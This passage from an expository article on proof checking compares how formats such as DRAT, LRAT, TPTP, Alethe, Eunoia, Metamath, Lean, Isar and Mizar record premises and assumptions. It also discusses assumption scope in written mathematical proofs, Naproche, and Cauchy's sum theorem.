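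Lemmas can also use other lemmas. The elaborator gives each lemma's proof a guard variable, which marks its clauses as holding only inside that proof, much as a bar does for a subproof. RAT steps depend on which clauses are active, so in their examples Bryant and colleagues put all such steps before the first application of a lemma.

They measured the effect on two families of graph-colouring problems. The table gives the number of clauses added with a separate copy of the proof for each use, and with the elaborator's single proof:

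```
problem                       separate copies    one proof
queen graph, 8×8 board                134,352        5,126
queen graph, 9×9 board                247,320        7,198
queen graph, 10×10 board              427,240        9,773
Mycielski graph M6                     28,171       13,221
Mycielski graph M7                    211,033       59,190
Mycielski graph M8                  1,653,905      248,343
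```

In a queen graph, two squares are connected if a queen can move between them. The lemma states that if n colours are enough for an n×n board, each full row, column and long diagonal contains every colour. The figures cover only this part of the proof. For the 10×10 board, the complete proof has 403,613 clauses, most of them from the solver that finishes the problem. But the solver takes 12.5 seconds with the facts from the lemma and can't finish within an hour without them.

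Mycielski graphs contain no triangles but need more colours as they get larger. The proof works down from each graph to the next smaller one, and each lemma uses the one below it several times, so the proof grows factorially if each use gets a separate copy. For M8, the largest graph tested, the elaborated DRAT proof is only about 5% longer than the DRATL version.

A third test used a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, which dominoes can't cover. For a 20×20 board, the solver Kissat writes a proof with over 65 million clauses. A direct argument that counts modulo 3 keeps the proof within a million clauses for boards up to 140×140, and lemmas extend this to 384×384. Most of the improvement over Kissat comes from the counting argument. At 1,000×1,000, lemmas make the counting proof over nine times smaller, which leaves it shorter than the formula it refutes.

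Checking hasn't kept up with these gains. Bryant and colleagues could verify the chessboard proofs with lemmas only up to 420×420, because DRAT-trim, which has to search for the missing hints, took more than 30,000 seconds on larger boards. They propose having the elaborator write LRAT directly, since it already has the information about how each step follows.

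## Judging where solver and proof-assistant formats fall

If a proof format leaves out any of the four parts of a line, the checker has to rebuild it. Among SAT proof formats, LRAT lists the premises while DRAT omits them, and neither has subproofs. Other provers and proof assistants work in richer logics, and most of their formats have temporary assumptions or something that replaces them.

To compare the formats, we can write the same short argument in each, here the first six lines of the running example. These lines assume p→q, q→r and p, derive r, and discharge p to get p→r.

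### Assumptions stored with every result

TPTP is a family of text formats that many automatic theorem provers share. A derivation is a list of named formulas, each with a record of how the prover inferred it, and the record has an optional field for assumptions. Lines 5 and 6 of the sample could look like this:

```
fof(5, plain, r,
    inference(mp, [status(thm), assumptions([1,2,3])], [2,4])).
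fof(6, plain, p => r,
    inference(discharge, [status(thm), assumptions([1,2])], [3,5])).
```

The last list in each record contains the premises. This is Suppes's notation in a different syntax, and a checker that uses these lists can test them in the same way.

TPTP lets each prover name its own rules, so the checker can't look up what "mp" or "discharge" permits. It has to test whether the formula follows from its premises, usually by calling another theorem prover. That test doesn't cover the assumptions. If line 6 listed no assumptions, a prover would still confirm that p→r follows from r, so the checker has to compute the assumption lists separately.

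Many provers never need the field for assumptions, because they negate the conjecture and derive a contradiction without any temporary assumptions. All proofs in the Proover Competition, a contest for proof checkers, are of this kind. The rules in Proover Competition's *Proof Structure* let a checker call a theorem prover on a step, but only with that step and its premises. They also forbid proving the whole conjecture again as a sanity check. Without these restrictions, a checker could ignore the proof and solve the problem itself.

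Two of the contest's rules need more than a local check. Steps may come in any order, so comparing line numbers isn't enough to rule out circular citations. A proof may also replace "there is a y" with a new name for that y, a step known as Skolemization. As with Suppes's made-up names, the new formula doesn't follow from the old one. The step is safe only if the name is new, and checking that requires more than the step and its premise.

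HOL Light and the other HOL systems store the assumptions in memory. Their kernel, the small part of the program that alone can create theorems, represents each theorem as a formula together with its hypotheses. The sample is a short program:

```
DISCH `p:bool`
  (MP (ASSUME `q ==> r`)
      (MP (ASSUME `p ==> q`) (ASSUME `p:bool`)))
```

`ASSUME` creates a theorem whose only hypothesis is its own formula, `MP` takes the union of two sets of hypotheses, and `DISCH` removes p from the hypotheses. The result is the theorem that p→r follows from p→q and q→r. The rule for "for all" fails if the variable occurs in a hypothesis, which blocks the false proof that every number is 0. As with dependency sets, the checker doesn't need a separate scope test.

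However, HOL Light normally discards the proof once the program has run and keeps only the theorem. To check it again, someone has to rerun the program or have a modified system record the steps.

Metamath has no temporary assumptions, so p has to appear in front of each formula that depends on it. Its library contains the sample as a theorem called `syl`, with `ph`, `ps` and `ch` in place of p, q and r. The two hypotheses are `syl.1` (ph→ps) and `syl.2` (ps→ch), and the whole proof is a list of eleven labels:

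```
wph wps wch syl.1 wps wch wi wph syl.2 a1i mpd
```

The checker reads them from left to right and keeps a stack:

```
labels          effect
wph wps wch     add the formulas ph, ps and ch
syl.1           adds the hypothesis ph→ps
wps wch wi      add the formula ps→ch, not yet as something proved
wph             adds the formula ph
syl.2           adds the hypothesis ps→ch
a1i             replaces the last three entries by ph→(ps→ch)
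mpd             replaces everything by ph→ch
```

The theorem `a1i` lets us infer B→A from any A, and `mpd` lets us infer A→C from A→B and A→(B→C). The proof names these theorems but identifies their premises only by position on the stack, and it states no intermediate formulas. The checker has to rebuild those formulas, as with Meredith's condensed detachment. But Metamath proofs also specify what to substitute for each variable, as `wps wch wi` does here, so the checker never has to search for a substitution.

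Longer Metamath proofs often use the single letter `ph` for the entire context. A later proof that uses the theorem can substitute any conjunction of assumptions for `ph`. This avoids most of the extra length that comes from writing a long context in front of every line.

### Alethe names premises but not the context

SMT solvers (short for satisfiability modulo theories) extend SAT solving with equality, arithmetic and quantifiers. Two of them, veriT and cvc5, can write proofs in a format called Alethe:

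```
(assume h1 (=> p q))
(assume h2 (=> q r))
(anchor :step t1)
(assume t1.h3 p)
(step t1.t1 (cl (not p) q) :rule implies :premises (h1))
(step t1.t2 (cl (not q) r) :rule implies :premises (h2))
(step t1.t3 (cl r) :rule resolution :premises (t1.t2 t1.t1 t1.h3))
(step t1 (cl (not p) r) :rule subproof :discharge (t1.h3))
```

The `anchor` line opens a subproof, and the last line closes it. Each step lists its clause (after `cl`), its rule and its premises. The result ¬p∨r is p→r in clause form.

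The closing step names the assumption it discharges but not its premise r, which is the last line before it. A comment in an undated draft of the Alethe specification raises the option of naming that line too, but says that a step normally may not cite anything from a deeper subproof.

The steps also don't list the assumptions in force. *Reconstruction of SMT proofs with Lambdapi*, by Coltellacci, Dowek and Merz, uses an abstract notation in which each Alethe step starts with its context, which holds variables and what to substitute for them. The file format leaves the context out, so a checker has to collect it from the surrounding anchors. According to its release notes, Alethe now allows `assume` only at the start of the proof or directly after an anchor, so a checker can find everything a subproof assumes in that subproof's opening lines.

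### May a step cite a line outside its subproof?

In the sample, t1.t1 cites h1, which lies outside the subproof. Fitch's notation allows this, but it was an open design question for Alethe. According to the issue *Premises from outside of a subproof* in the project's tracker, veriT never cites outer lines, cvc5 can, and the developers still had to find out whether doing so is always fine.

The draft specification agrees with veriT. It defines a valid proof by removing subproofs one at a time, starting with one that contains no others. The checker confirms that every step inside cites only lines of the same subproof, checks the steps under the subproof's context, and then replaces the whole subproof with a single step that states its conclusion. The sample is invalid by this definition.

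It is easy to repair. The subproof can assume p→q and q→r again, and a step outside can then remove them:

```
(anchor :step t1)
(assume t1.h1 (=> p q))
(assume t1.h2 (=> q r))
(assume t1.h3 p)
   ...
(step t1 (cl (not (=> p q)) (not (=> q r)) (not p) r)
    :rule subproof :discharge (t1.h1 t1.h2 t1.h3))
(step t2 (cl (not p) r) :rule resolution :premises (t1 h1 h2))
```

As under Jaśkowski's rule for boxes, the copying makes the proof longer but lets a checker verify the subproof without seeing the rest of the file.

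For ordinary assumptions, cvc5's practice is sound because, as in Fitch's notation, an inner step keeps all the assumptions of the outer steps.

Anchors can also rename variables, however, which can make it unsound to cite an outer line. Suppose an outer anchor renames x to y. A step under it may then state x=y, which means only that x becomes y after the renaming. If an inner anchor renames x to z, the same formula means z=y there, which has not been proved. Citing the outer line inside the inner subproof could lead to the conclusion that "everything is P" is equivalent to "y is P". So a checker that accepts outer citations should reject them if an anchor in between renames a variable that occurs in the cited line. This condition is derived here from the meaning of the contexts, not taken from the specification.

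### What an Alethe checker has to work out

The main independent checker for Alethe is Carcara, from SMITE, a research group at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil. An example in Carcara's manual has an inner step that cites an outer line, so Carcara evidently allows this, as cvc5 does. It classifies a proof as valid, invalid or "holey", where "holey" means that it found no errors but had to skip some steps.

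Carcara's developers tested it on 39,229 proofs from veriT, 92 gigabytes in all. It rejected 378 of them, just under one percent. The faulty steps simplified quantifiers or flattened nested "and"s and "or"s. On a quick inspection, the reasoning behind these steps seemed sound, but veriT had written it down incorrectly.

Checking took less time than solving for 82% of the problems. It took more than ten times as long as solving in only 24 cases, each of which needed less than 0.6 seconds.

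Finding the cited lines costs almost nothing, because Carcara converts their names into positions in an array. The expensive work comes from details that solvers may leave out:

- A step may turn a=b into b=a anywhere in a formula without mentioning it. Two formulas that look different can then count as the same, and the checker has to go through both to find out.
- Resolution steps needn't name the literals on which they resolve. Carcara guesses them by comparing the premises with the conclusion, and falls back on unit propagation if that fails.
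- Variable renamings accumulate when subproofs are nested. For deeply nested definitions, Carcara has to compute and apply large substitutions.
- A rule called `lia_generic` states a fact about integers without any justification. Checking it is as hard as solving the arithmetic problem, so Carcara leaves it as a hole.

The flipped equalities even affect the opening assumptions, which must match assertions in the original problem. If a problem has many long, similar assertions, comparing each assumption with all of them can take longer than the rest of the check.

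Carcara can also rewrite a proof to include the missing details. For the veriT proofs, it made every flipped equality a separate step. Total checking time then fell by 6%, but the longer files took longer to read, so there was almost no overall gain. Explicit steps are more useful when the checker is slow at finding them. Isabelle, for example, normalizes both formulas before comparing them, and the extra steps would make this unnecessary.

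The arithmetic holes are a better case for rewriting. Carcara used cvc5 to justify the `lia_generic` steps in 261 proofs. This timed out on 13 proofs and eliminated all such steps from 166 of the others. The new proofs still had holes, but these were simple rewriting steps.

A proof line can also lack context unrelated to assumptions. In older versions of Alethe, "123" could be an integer or a real number, depending on which logic the original problem declared. Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues changed the format in *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL* so that 123 is always an integer and 123.0 is always real. A checker can now determine the number's type from the line alone.

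They ran into problems with hidden context again when they extended Isabelle to check cvc5's proofs. A bug in how Isabelle read the renamings at an anchor made a later step fail, even though the code for that step was correct. They then built a tool to test the handling of single steps, but it excludes the rules that open subproofs because it would have to reproduce their context. Carcara has a command that extracts a single step from a proof for testing. If the step is inside a subproof, the command must also keep all the surrounding anchors, the closing step, and the line just before the closing step.

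### Eunoia names premises but can omit formulas

cvc5's developers now have a format of their own, Eunoia, which Dunne and Burel (2026), in *eo2lp*, call the "spiritual successor" of Alethe. In Eunoia the sample is shorter:

```
(assume @p1 (=> p q))
(assume @p2 (=> q r))
(assume-push @p3 p)
(step @p4 :rule modus_ponens :premises (@p3 @p1))
(step @p5 :rule modus_ponens :premises (@p4 @p2))
(step-pop @p6 :rule scope :premises (@p5))
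```

`assume-push` opens a subproof and `step-pop` closes it. The closing step names its premise, unlike in Alethe. Part of the saving comes from the rules. Lachnitt and colleagues point out that Alethe has no modus ponens, so a translation has to turn the implication into a clause and then resolve.

cvc5 also usually leaves out the formula each step proves, though Eunoia lets a solver include it. In the example in cvc5's *Proof format*, only the last of the 22 steps, which derives a contradiction, includes its formula. The checker matches @p3 and @p1 with the rule for modus ponens, finds that @p4 must prove q, and uses this to work out what @p5 proves.

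Eunoia is therefore close to Van Gelder's %RPT format, which also names the premises and omits the result. Each step depends on formulas that the checker has just rebuilt, so the checker can't verify the steps independently. Some rules also run small programs. For example, the rule for reordering a clause takes the new clause as an argument and runs a program that tests whether it contains all the literals of the old one.

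cvc5's own checker for these proofs is Ethos, a program written in C++. It reads the solver's rules from a separate file, so anyone who relies on Ethos has to trust that file as well as the program. The developers of *Lean-SMT* (2025), a tool that replays cvc5's proofs inside Lean, compared the two. Ethos verified 98% of about 21,500 proofs. Lean-SMT verified 71%, and for most problems its checking time was within a factor of ten of Ethos's. In return, its results depend only on the Lean kernel.

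Much of the difference in coverage probably comes from missing rules. In *Automatically Translating Proof Systems for SMT Solvers to the λΠ-calculus*, Dunne and Burel report that Lean-SMT covers about 200 of cvc5's 662 rules, and somebody had to prove each of those 200 as a Lean theorem. Their own program automatically translates the rules for another proof checker, LambdaPi. It covered 359 rules, and LambdaPi verified 1,002 of 1,036 proofs, in 0.47 seconds on average. But LambdaPi accepts the translated rules as axioms, so it would not catch an unsound rule.

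The translation as defined is also weak on scope, because it turns every assumption into a permanent constant, including those that `assume-push` opens. LambdaPi would accept a step that cites p after the subproof that assumes p has closed. Only Ethos would catch the error, unless the translation program handles scope in a way the definition leaves out.

### Lean and Rocq check terms

Lean and Rocq users write tactic scripts, but what the kernel checks is a term, an expression in a programming language with very precise types. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. In Lean, the sample is one line:

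```
fun (hpq : p → q) (hqr : q → r) (hp : p) => hqr (hpq hp)
```

The line describes a function that takes proofs of p→q, q→r and p and returns a proof of r, so it discharges all three assumptions and proves the full theorem. Each name after `fun` is a binder that introduces an assumption, as a bar does in Fitch's notation. The assumption stays available until the end of the term.

cvc5 treats assumptions in much the same way internally. cvc5's *Proof rules* compare an assumption to a free variable and describe the `SCOPE` rule, which discharges it, as a binder.

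The kernel identifies a variable by counting binders outwards, starting from 0, instead of storing its name. In the last part of the term, hp is 0, hqr is 1 and hpq is 2, so `hqr (hpq hp)` becomes 1 (2 0). The numbering makes scope easy to check, because a variable is in scope if its number is smaller than the number of binders around it. No number refers to a line in a closed subproof, so a term can't cite one.

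The term states the assumptions but not the intermediate results. The kernel computes that `hpq hp` proves q, then compares q with the formula `hqr` requires. In the sample the two formulas are identical, but the kernel also accepts formulas that become identical after computation.

Dunne and Burel give the corresponding rule for LambdaPi, whose type system is simpler than Lean's or Rocq's. Under this rule, a proof of one statement also proves any other statement that computes to the same thing. For instance, 2+2=4 can be proved using only the fact that everything equals itself, because the kernel computes 2+2 and gets 4.

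This makes proofs short, but the time needed to check a step no longer depends on its length. To check a one-word proof that a certain program returns 0 on the input 1,000, the kernel has to run the program. Richard Statman proved in 1979 that even for the simply typed lambda calculus, a much simpler language, the time needed to decide whether two terms compute to the same result can exceed any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Ordinary proofs take far less time, but these comparisons can take up most of the checking time when a proof relies on heavy computation.

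A term can thus name every premise and keep every assumption in its proper scope, and still be expensive to check.

### Isar and Mizar are closer to written mathematics

Isabelle's proof language Isar and the older Mizar try to keep proofs readable, so nearly every step states its formula. In Isar, the sample could be:

```
lemma assumes pq: "p --> q" and qr: "q --> r"
  shows "p --> r"
proof
  assume p
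  with pq have q by (rule mp)
  with qr show r by (rule mp)
qed
```

The author names pq and qr but not the results p and q, although each step needs one of them. The word `with` adds the previous result to the named premises, and `then` uses the previous result alone. The checker only has to remember the latest result, so these implicit references need no search. But they are easy to break, because if the author inserts an unrelated fact between the last two steps, `with` picks up that fact instead of q.

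Mizar works similarly. Here is part of a proof that if x is a subset of y and y is a subset of z, then x is a subset of z:

```
assume A1: x c= y & y c= z;
let a be object;
assume a in x;
then a in y by A1, TARSKI:def 3;
hence a in z by A1, TARSKI:def 3;
```

`TARSKI:def 3` is the library's definition of a subset. `then` refers to the statement just before it, and `hence` does the same but also marks the step as a conclusion of the proof. After each `assume` or `hence`, Mizar updates what remains to be proved, so the checker keeps a hidden state like that of a tactic script. This state is easier to follow than a tactic script's because the steps include their formulas.

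In both languages, the harder task is to see how the premises lead to the conclusion. Mizar's `by` gives no rule, so a built-in prover of limited strength has to work out the inference, much as with Quine's single rule. Isar users can name a rule, as in the sample, but they often write `by auto` instead. Isabelle then searches through hundreds of library facts that neither the step nor the surrounding proof mentions, so a change in a different file can affect whether the step succeeds.

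### Context that lets proofs run separately

If a step states its result, later steps can use that result before the step is checked. Isabelle can therefore check the `by` parts of a proof on separate processor cores while it reads the rest. Carcara can also distribute the steps of an Alethe proof over several threads, but according to SMITE's manual, it still reads the file, often the slowest part, on a single thread.

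A closed subproof is well suited to parallel checking. In the SMT proof format that c-cube's *Composite rule* describes, a subproof that assumes A and B and ends with the clause C contributes C∨¬A∨¬B to the surrounding proof. The page recommends checking the subproof in parallel with the steps that use this clause. Because the clause includes the negated assumptions, those steps can be checked without any other information about the subproof.

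Rocq and Lean had to change how authors declare context before they could fully separate proofs from statements. Both let an author declare variables and hypotheses once for a whole section of a file:

```
Section Example.
Variable n : nat.
Hypothesis Hn : n = 0.
Lemma zero_eq : 0 = 0.
Proof. ... Qed.
End Example.
```

When the section ends, Rocq adds to each lemma the variables and hypotheses it depends on. If the omitted proof doesn't use Hn, the lemma remains 0=0. If it does, even unnecessarily, the lemma becomes "for every n, if n=0, then 0=0". So by default Rocq has to process the proof to determine the lemma's exact statement outside the section, and a small change to the proof can break a later file.

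`Proof using Hn`, or `Proof using` with no names after it, declares in advance which hypotheses the proof may use. This determines the final statement immediately, so Rocq can postpone the proof or give it to another process. Rocq must still check that the proof stays within the declared list, but it can postpone that check too.

Lean made the change compulsory for theorems in version 4.12, in 2024. Before that, a theorem could pick up section variables that only its proof mentioned. Now a theorem receives only the variables that its statement mentions, those the author adds with the command `include`, and certain automatic arguments that depend on them. Editing a proof can no longer change the theorem, and later versions of Lean use this to process proofs in parallel. Authors occasionally have to add an `include` line because a proof needs a hypothesis that the statement doesn't mention.

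Declaring the context once per theorem, rather than on every line, was enough for this in both systems, because the proofs inside a section only need to be independent of one another.

### Checking whole libraries

The differences add up in large libraries. Metamath's main library has more than 40,000 proofs, and fast checkers can verify them all in seconds. Each proof contains its own substitutions, and checking a step means replacing variables and comparing strings.

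Building Lean's library Mathlib from its source files takes many hours of processor time. Some of that is due to the library's size, but most of it goes into running tactic scripts and searching for details that the scripts omit. Anyone who only wants to confirm the results can skip this work and recheck the finished terms with the kernel, which is much faster. The terms already contain the premises that the tactics found, which are much like the hints in LRAT.

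Using a different program for this second check also protects against bugs in the original kernel. For example, Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean, a Lean checker written in Lean, can verify all of Mathlib and takes 20 to 50 percent longer than the official kernel. Writing a second checker for Metamath is far less work than writing one for Lean because Metamath's rules are so simple, and programmers have written many Metamath checkers.

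These figures fit the pattern of the SAT experiments, but they don't show how much time explicit details save, because the libraries contain different mathematics and the kernels implement different logics.

In the table below, "in blocks" means the file marks where an assumption begins and ends, and the checker has to work out which assumptions are in force at a given step.

| Format | Formula of each step | Premises | Assumptions | What the checker has to work out |
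|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAT | stated | omitted | no subproofs | the premises |
| LRAT | stated | named | no subproofs | very little, except at RAT steps |
| TPTP | stated | named | optional list on each step | whether the step follows; circular citations |
| Alethe | stated | named, except at closing steps | in blocks | the context, flipped equalities, some resolution literals and arithmetic |
| Eunoia | usually omitted by cvc5 | named | in blocks | the formulas |
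| Metamath | omitted | by position on a stack | written before "→" | the formulas, without a search |
| HOL | kept in memory | passed to the rule | stored with each theorem | nothing during the run; a recheck repeats the run |
| Lean and Rocq terms | mostly omitted | named or numbered | at binders | the formulas, and whether two of them agree after computation |
| Isar | stated | named, implicit (`then`, `with`) or found by search | in blocks | how the premises lead to the result |
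| Mizar | stated | named or implicit (`then`, `hence`) | in blocks | how the premises lead to the result; what remains to be proved |

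## Checking the assumptions in a written mathematical proof

Mathematicians rarely number their steps or draw bars beside their assumptions, so a reader has to work out both from the wording. The standard proof that √2 is irrational shows how much work this takes. In the table below, a premise is named if the author gives its number or describes it, and signalled if only a word such as "hence" or "this" points back to it. L is the fact that every fraction can be reduced to lowest terms, and E is the fact that a whole number is even if its square is even. Definitions and routine algebra don't count as premises.

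| Sentence | Named | Signalled | Left out | Assumptions in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suppose that √2 is rational. | | | | 1 |
| 2. Then √2 = a/b for some whole numbers a and b with no common factor. | | 1 | L | 1, 2 |
| 3. Squaring this equation gives a² = 2b². | | 2 | | 1, 2 |
| 4. Hence a² is even. | | 3 | | 1, 2 |
| 5. It follows that a is even. | | 4 | E | 1, 2 |
| 6. Let a = 2c. | | | 5 | 1, 2, 6 |
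| 7. Then 2b² = 4c², that is, b² = 2c². | | 6 | 3 | 1, 2, 6 |
| 8. So b is even too. | | 7 | E | 1, 2, 6 |
| 9. This contradicts the choice of a and b. | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1, 2, 6 |
| 10. Therefore √2 is irrational. | | 9 | | none |

The proof uses premises 15 times. The author names one, signals eight and leaves out six. All eight signals refer to the previous sentence, as `then` does in Isar, so the reader doesn't have to search for the premises. Of the six left out, three are earlier sentences and three are uses of L or E, which the proof never states. E is worth checking because the same claim about divisibility by 4 is false, since 4 divides 2² but not 2.

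By sentence 6, three assumptions are in force, but only one begins with "suppose". The other two introduce a, b and c as names for numbers that must exist if √2 is rational. The "therefore" in sentence 10 closes all three, which is safe because the contradiction doesn't depend on which a, b and c the author picked.

### Words that open and close assumptions

Formal notations leave out words like "suppose" and "hence". Cordes and Reinmuth (2017), in *Commentary and Illocutionary Expressions in Linear Calculi of Natural Deduction*, argue that this is why such notations need commentary that has no counterpart in the original proof. In prose, the words have to do the work:

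```
phrase                              effect
let x be a real number; fix x       opens a name for any number of that kind
suppose; assume                     opens an assumption
let a = 2c; choose N such that      names something that must exist
put c = a/2                         introduces an abbreviation
in the second case                  closes one case and opens the next
without loss of generality          opens an assumption and claims that
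                                    the remaining cases reduce to it
since x was arbitrary               closes x and generalizes
a contradiction; in either case     closes a supposition or a set of cases
throughout this chapter             opens an assumption until the chapter ends
```

In the textbook *Practical Foundations of Mathematics*, "let" and "suppose" open a proof box, "thus" closes it, and "if … otherwise" marks out cases. But in practice, "let" can introduce an arbitrary number or name a particular one, as in sentence 6, and "thus" often introduces an ordinary step.

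"Without loss of generality" needs a separate check, because the author skips part of the proof. If a claim about two numbers a and b stays the same when they are swapped, one may assume a ≤ b. The claim that b − a is never negative changes when a and b are swapped, so assuming a ≤ b would seem to prove a false claim.

Standing assumptions are easy to miss because they may be many pages away. Leslie Lamport's *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011) gives an example from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. Spivak's Mean Value Theorem concerns an interval (a, b) and needs a < b, but the statement of the theorem omits that condition. Where Spivak introduces the interval notation, he remarks that a < b is "almost always assumed (explicitly if one has been careful, implicitly otherwise)".

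### How often authors mark them

*ProofLang*, by Hammer, Noda and Stone, collects 3.7 million proofs from papers on the preprint server arXiv. Of the 38.9 million sentences in these proofs, 436,000 begin with "suppose" and another 263,000 with "assume", which together is about one sentence in 56, or one for every five proofs. Many more assumptions must be introduced in other ways, such as mid-sentence or with "let". The corpus replaces every reference to a numbered result with the same marker, which would make references easy to count, but Hammer and colleagues don't report a total.

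Authors seem to open assumptions in more standard ways than they close them. In *The Language of Proofs*, Tanswell and Inglis counted capitalized verbs in about five million words of proofs from early 2009. "Let" appeared 4,523 times per million words, "Suppose" 944 times and "Assume" 556 times. "We conclude" appeared 137 times per million words, and "Conclude" appeared as an opening verb in only one of 3,268 files. These counts exaggerate the difference, because authors often close an assumption with "thus" or "therefore", which are not verbs. But those words also introduce ordinary steps, so readers can't rely on them to find where an assumption ends.

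Variables often lack a declaration too. In *Symbol Declarations in Mathematical Writing*, Wolska and Grigore (2010) took ten symbols from each of 50 papers and looked at the first five places where each one appeared. They found explicit declarations for 337 of the 500 symbols, though at least 34 of these came only after the symbol's first use. Another 134 symbols had no declaration in those places, and the rest were unclear or affected by processing errors. Some of the undeclared symbols are presumably conventional, like n for a whole number, but a checker still has to know the convention.

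### Nested boxes in ordinary language

In linguistics, discourse representation theory describes which earlier names a sentence can refer to. Hans Kamp introduced it in the early 1980s, and Irene Heim independently developed a very similar theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007) explains, a listener builds up a mental "box" that lists the things under discussion, called discourse referents, and what the listener has learned about them. "A farmer chased a donkey" adds two referents, and "he caught it" can then refer to both.

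Words like "not" and "if" create boxes inside the main one. "Pedro doesn't own a donkey" can't be followed by "It is grey", because the donkey exists only in the inner box. "If Pedro owns a donkey, he beats it" creates one box for the if-part and one for the then-part. The then-part can use referents from the if-part and from the main box, but later sentences can't refer back to the donkey. The rule for available lines in Fitch's notation is much the same, except that it applies to formulas instead of names.

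The theory also explains why "a donkey" in the last example means every donkey that Pedro owns. A conditional is true only if every way of making its if-part true also allows the then-part to be true. For the same reason, "If a prime divides n², it divides n" is about all primes.

An assumption in a proof can stay in force for many sentences, so *Improving the Diproche CNL through Autoformalization via Large Language Models* (2023) warns against translating a proof into logic one sentence at a time. Claus Zinn extended Kamp's discourse representation structures to whole proofs. His program Vip could process two complete textbook proofs, according to *GFLean* (2024). In *From Proof Texts to Logic*, Veldman, Fisseni and colleagues describe another extension and an algorithm for checking the resulting structures.

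### How Naproche checks prose

The Naproche project, whose name stands for "natural language proof checking", turned this idea into a working checker. Carl and Koepke, in *Interpreting Naproche*, describe the system as it was in 2010. An author first rewrites a proof in a restricted form of English. The program then does the following:

1. It looks for trigger words, such as "suppose" for a new assumption and "qed" for the end of a proof.
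2. It uses them to build nested boxes.
3. For each claim, it reads off the assumptions available at that point.
4. It asks an automatic theorem prover to derive the claim from those assumptions and the results already proved.

One example, from Edmund Landau's textbook *Grundlagen der Analysis*, proves that 1·y = y for every y. Landau checks the case y = 1, then assumes that 1·y = y and derives 1·(y + 1) = y + 1. The words "Thus by induction" withdraw the assumption and generalize the result. A later step that needed the assumption would normally fail, because the prover would no longer receive it.

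When an author leaves out premises, the checker has to search for them, as it does with solver proofs that lack hints. Carl and Koepke report that checking fails when a gap is too large for the prover to fill in an acceptable time. Selecting the premises most likely to be useful greatly reduced running times.

Carl and Koepke were less satisfied with how Naproche closed assumptions, which relied on the word "thus". Under such a rule, changing "hence" to "thus" in sentence 4 of the √2 proof would end the supposition too early. They note that readers almost never doubt which assumptions are open, but leave open the question of how readers know. Lamport, however, thinks prose proofs are hard to understand partly because it can be difficult to determine an assumption's scope. Neither side gives measurements. Carl and Koepke worked with elementary textbooks, while Lamport's experience includes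 long proofs about algorithms, so both could be right about the proofs they know.

Mathematicians also use names in ways that the box rule seems to forbid. Cramer (2013), in *Proof-checking mathematical texts in controlled natural language*, gives the pattern "for every x there is an f(x) such that …". Under the usual rule, later sentences cannot refer to whatever exists for a given x. But writing f(x) also introduces a function f, which later sentences can use. Cramer shows that allowing this without limits leads to a contradiction similar to Russell's paradox, and develops a theory of functions that avoids it.

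According to *The Isabelle/Naproche Natural Language Proof Assistant*, Naproche is now part of Isabelle, and its input can be typeset as ordinary mathematical text. It has also been used for mathematics beyond elementary textbooks, since *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) cites a Naproche formalization of perfectoid rings, from modern number theory.

### An N chosen for one x and used for all

The notation f(x) is useful because it records what a choice depends on. Without it, an author can easily make this mistake:

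```
1  Let x be a number with 0 ≤ x < 1.
2  Choose N so that xⁿ < 1/2 for all n ≥ N.
3  Since x was arbitrary, xⁿ < 1/2 for all such x and all n ≥ N.
```

Sentence 2 is correct because the powers of x approach 0. The smallest possible N is 7 for x = 0.9, 69 for x = 0.99, and 693 for x = 0.999. For any N, some x closer to 1 needs a larger N, so sentence 3 is false.

The number x was arbitrary, but the author chose N after x, and the assumption about N mentions x. The formal variable condition therefore blocks generalizing over x at this point. The author has to discharge the assumption about N before generalizing over x, which gives only "for every x there is an N".

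The order of "for every" and "there is" separates two kinds of convergence. Suppose the functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on approach a function f:

- Pointwise convergence means that for every ε > 0 and every x, there is an N such that fₙ(x) is within ε of f(x) for all n ≥ N.
- Uniform convergence means that for every ε > 0, there is an N such that for every x, fₙ(x) is within ε of f(x) for all n ≥ N.

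### Cauchy's sum theorem

In 1821, Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a theorem about infinite sums of continuous functions (functions without jumps). According to *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021), the theorem seems to a modern reader to state that if such a sum converges pointwise, the result is also continuous. Niels Henrik Abel pointed out in 1826 that the theorem had exceptions.

A modern argument for the theorem shows where it goes wrong. Write s for the infinite sum and sₙ for the sum of its first n terms. To show that s is continuous at x:

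```
1  Let ε > 0.
2  Choose N so that s_N(x) is within ε/3 of s(x).
3  Since s_N is continuous, s_N(y) is within ε/3 of s_N(x)
   for all y close enough to x.
4  Also, s_N(y) is within ε/3 of s(y).
5  Hence s(y) is within ε of s(x).
```

The mistake is in sentence 4, which uses the N chosen for x at a different point y. Uniform convergence would justify this step, because one N would then work for every point.

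One example is the series sin x + (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 + …. At x = 0 every term is 0, so any N satisfies sentence 2. But just to the right of 0, the infinite sum is close to π/2, or about 1.57. If N is 1,000, the sum of the first 1,000 terms at y = 0.001 is only about 0.95. The difference of 0.62 hardly changes if we take a larger N and set y = 1/N.

In 1853, Cauchy restated the theorem and explained why an example like Abel's didn't contradict the new version. Historians disagree about what he changed. Many say he added uniform convergence. But Katz and Katz (2011), in *Cauchy's continuum*, object that the usual definition of uniform convergence needs two independent variables, x and n, while Cauchy's condition uses only x. They also point out that he explicitly considered the value generated by 1/n, which they read as an infinitesimal, a number closer to zero than any ordinary number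 except zero itself.

Abraham Robinson, who made infinitesimals rigorous in the 1960s, had proposed a similar reading. As *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) summarizes it, Cauchy's 1821 theorem was false because it required convergence only at ordinary points, and his 1853 version was true because it also required convergence at points that include infinitesimals. The sine series fails this stronger condition because the difference of about 0.62 remains at an infinitesimal x.

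Both readings of the 1853 version give a correct theorem because convergence at all these points is equivalent to uniform convergence, as *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* notes. Cauchy's text doesn't contain the modern definition, which is good evidence that he didn't formulate the condition that way, but weaker evidence about which ideas he had in mind. *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017) describes a long debate over whether he modified the 1821 condition or only clarified it. If he only clarified it, the original theorem may have been correct too. A checker can't settle that from the steps of the proof, because the answer depends on which values Cauchy allowed for x.

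### Lamport's structured proofs

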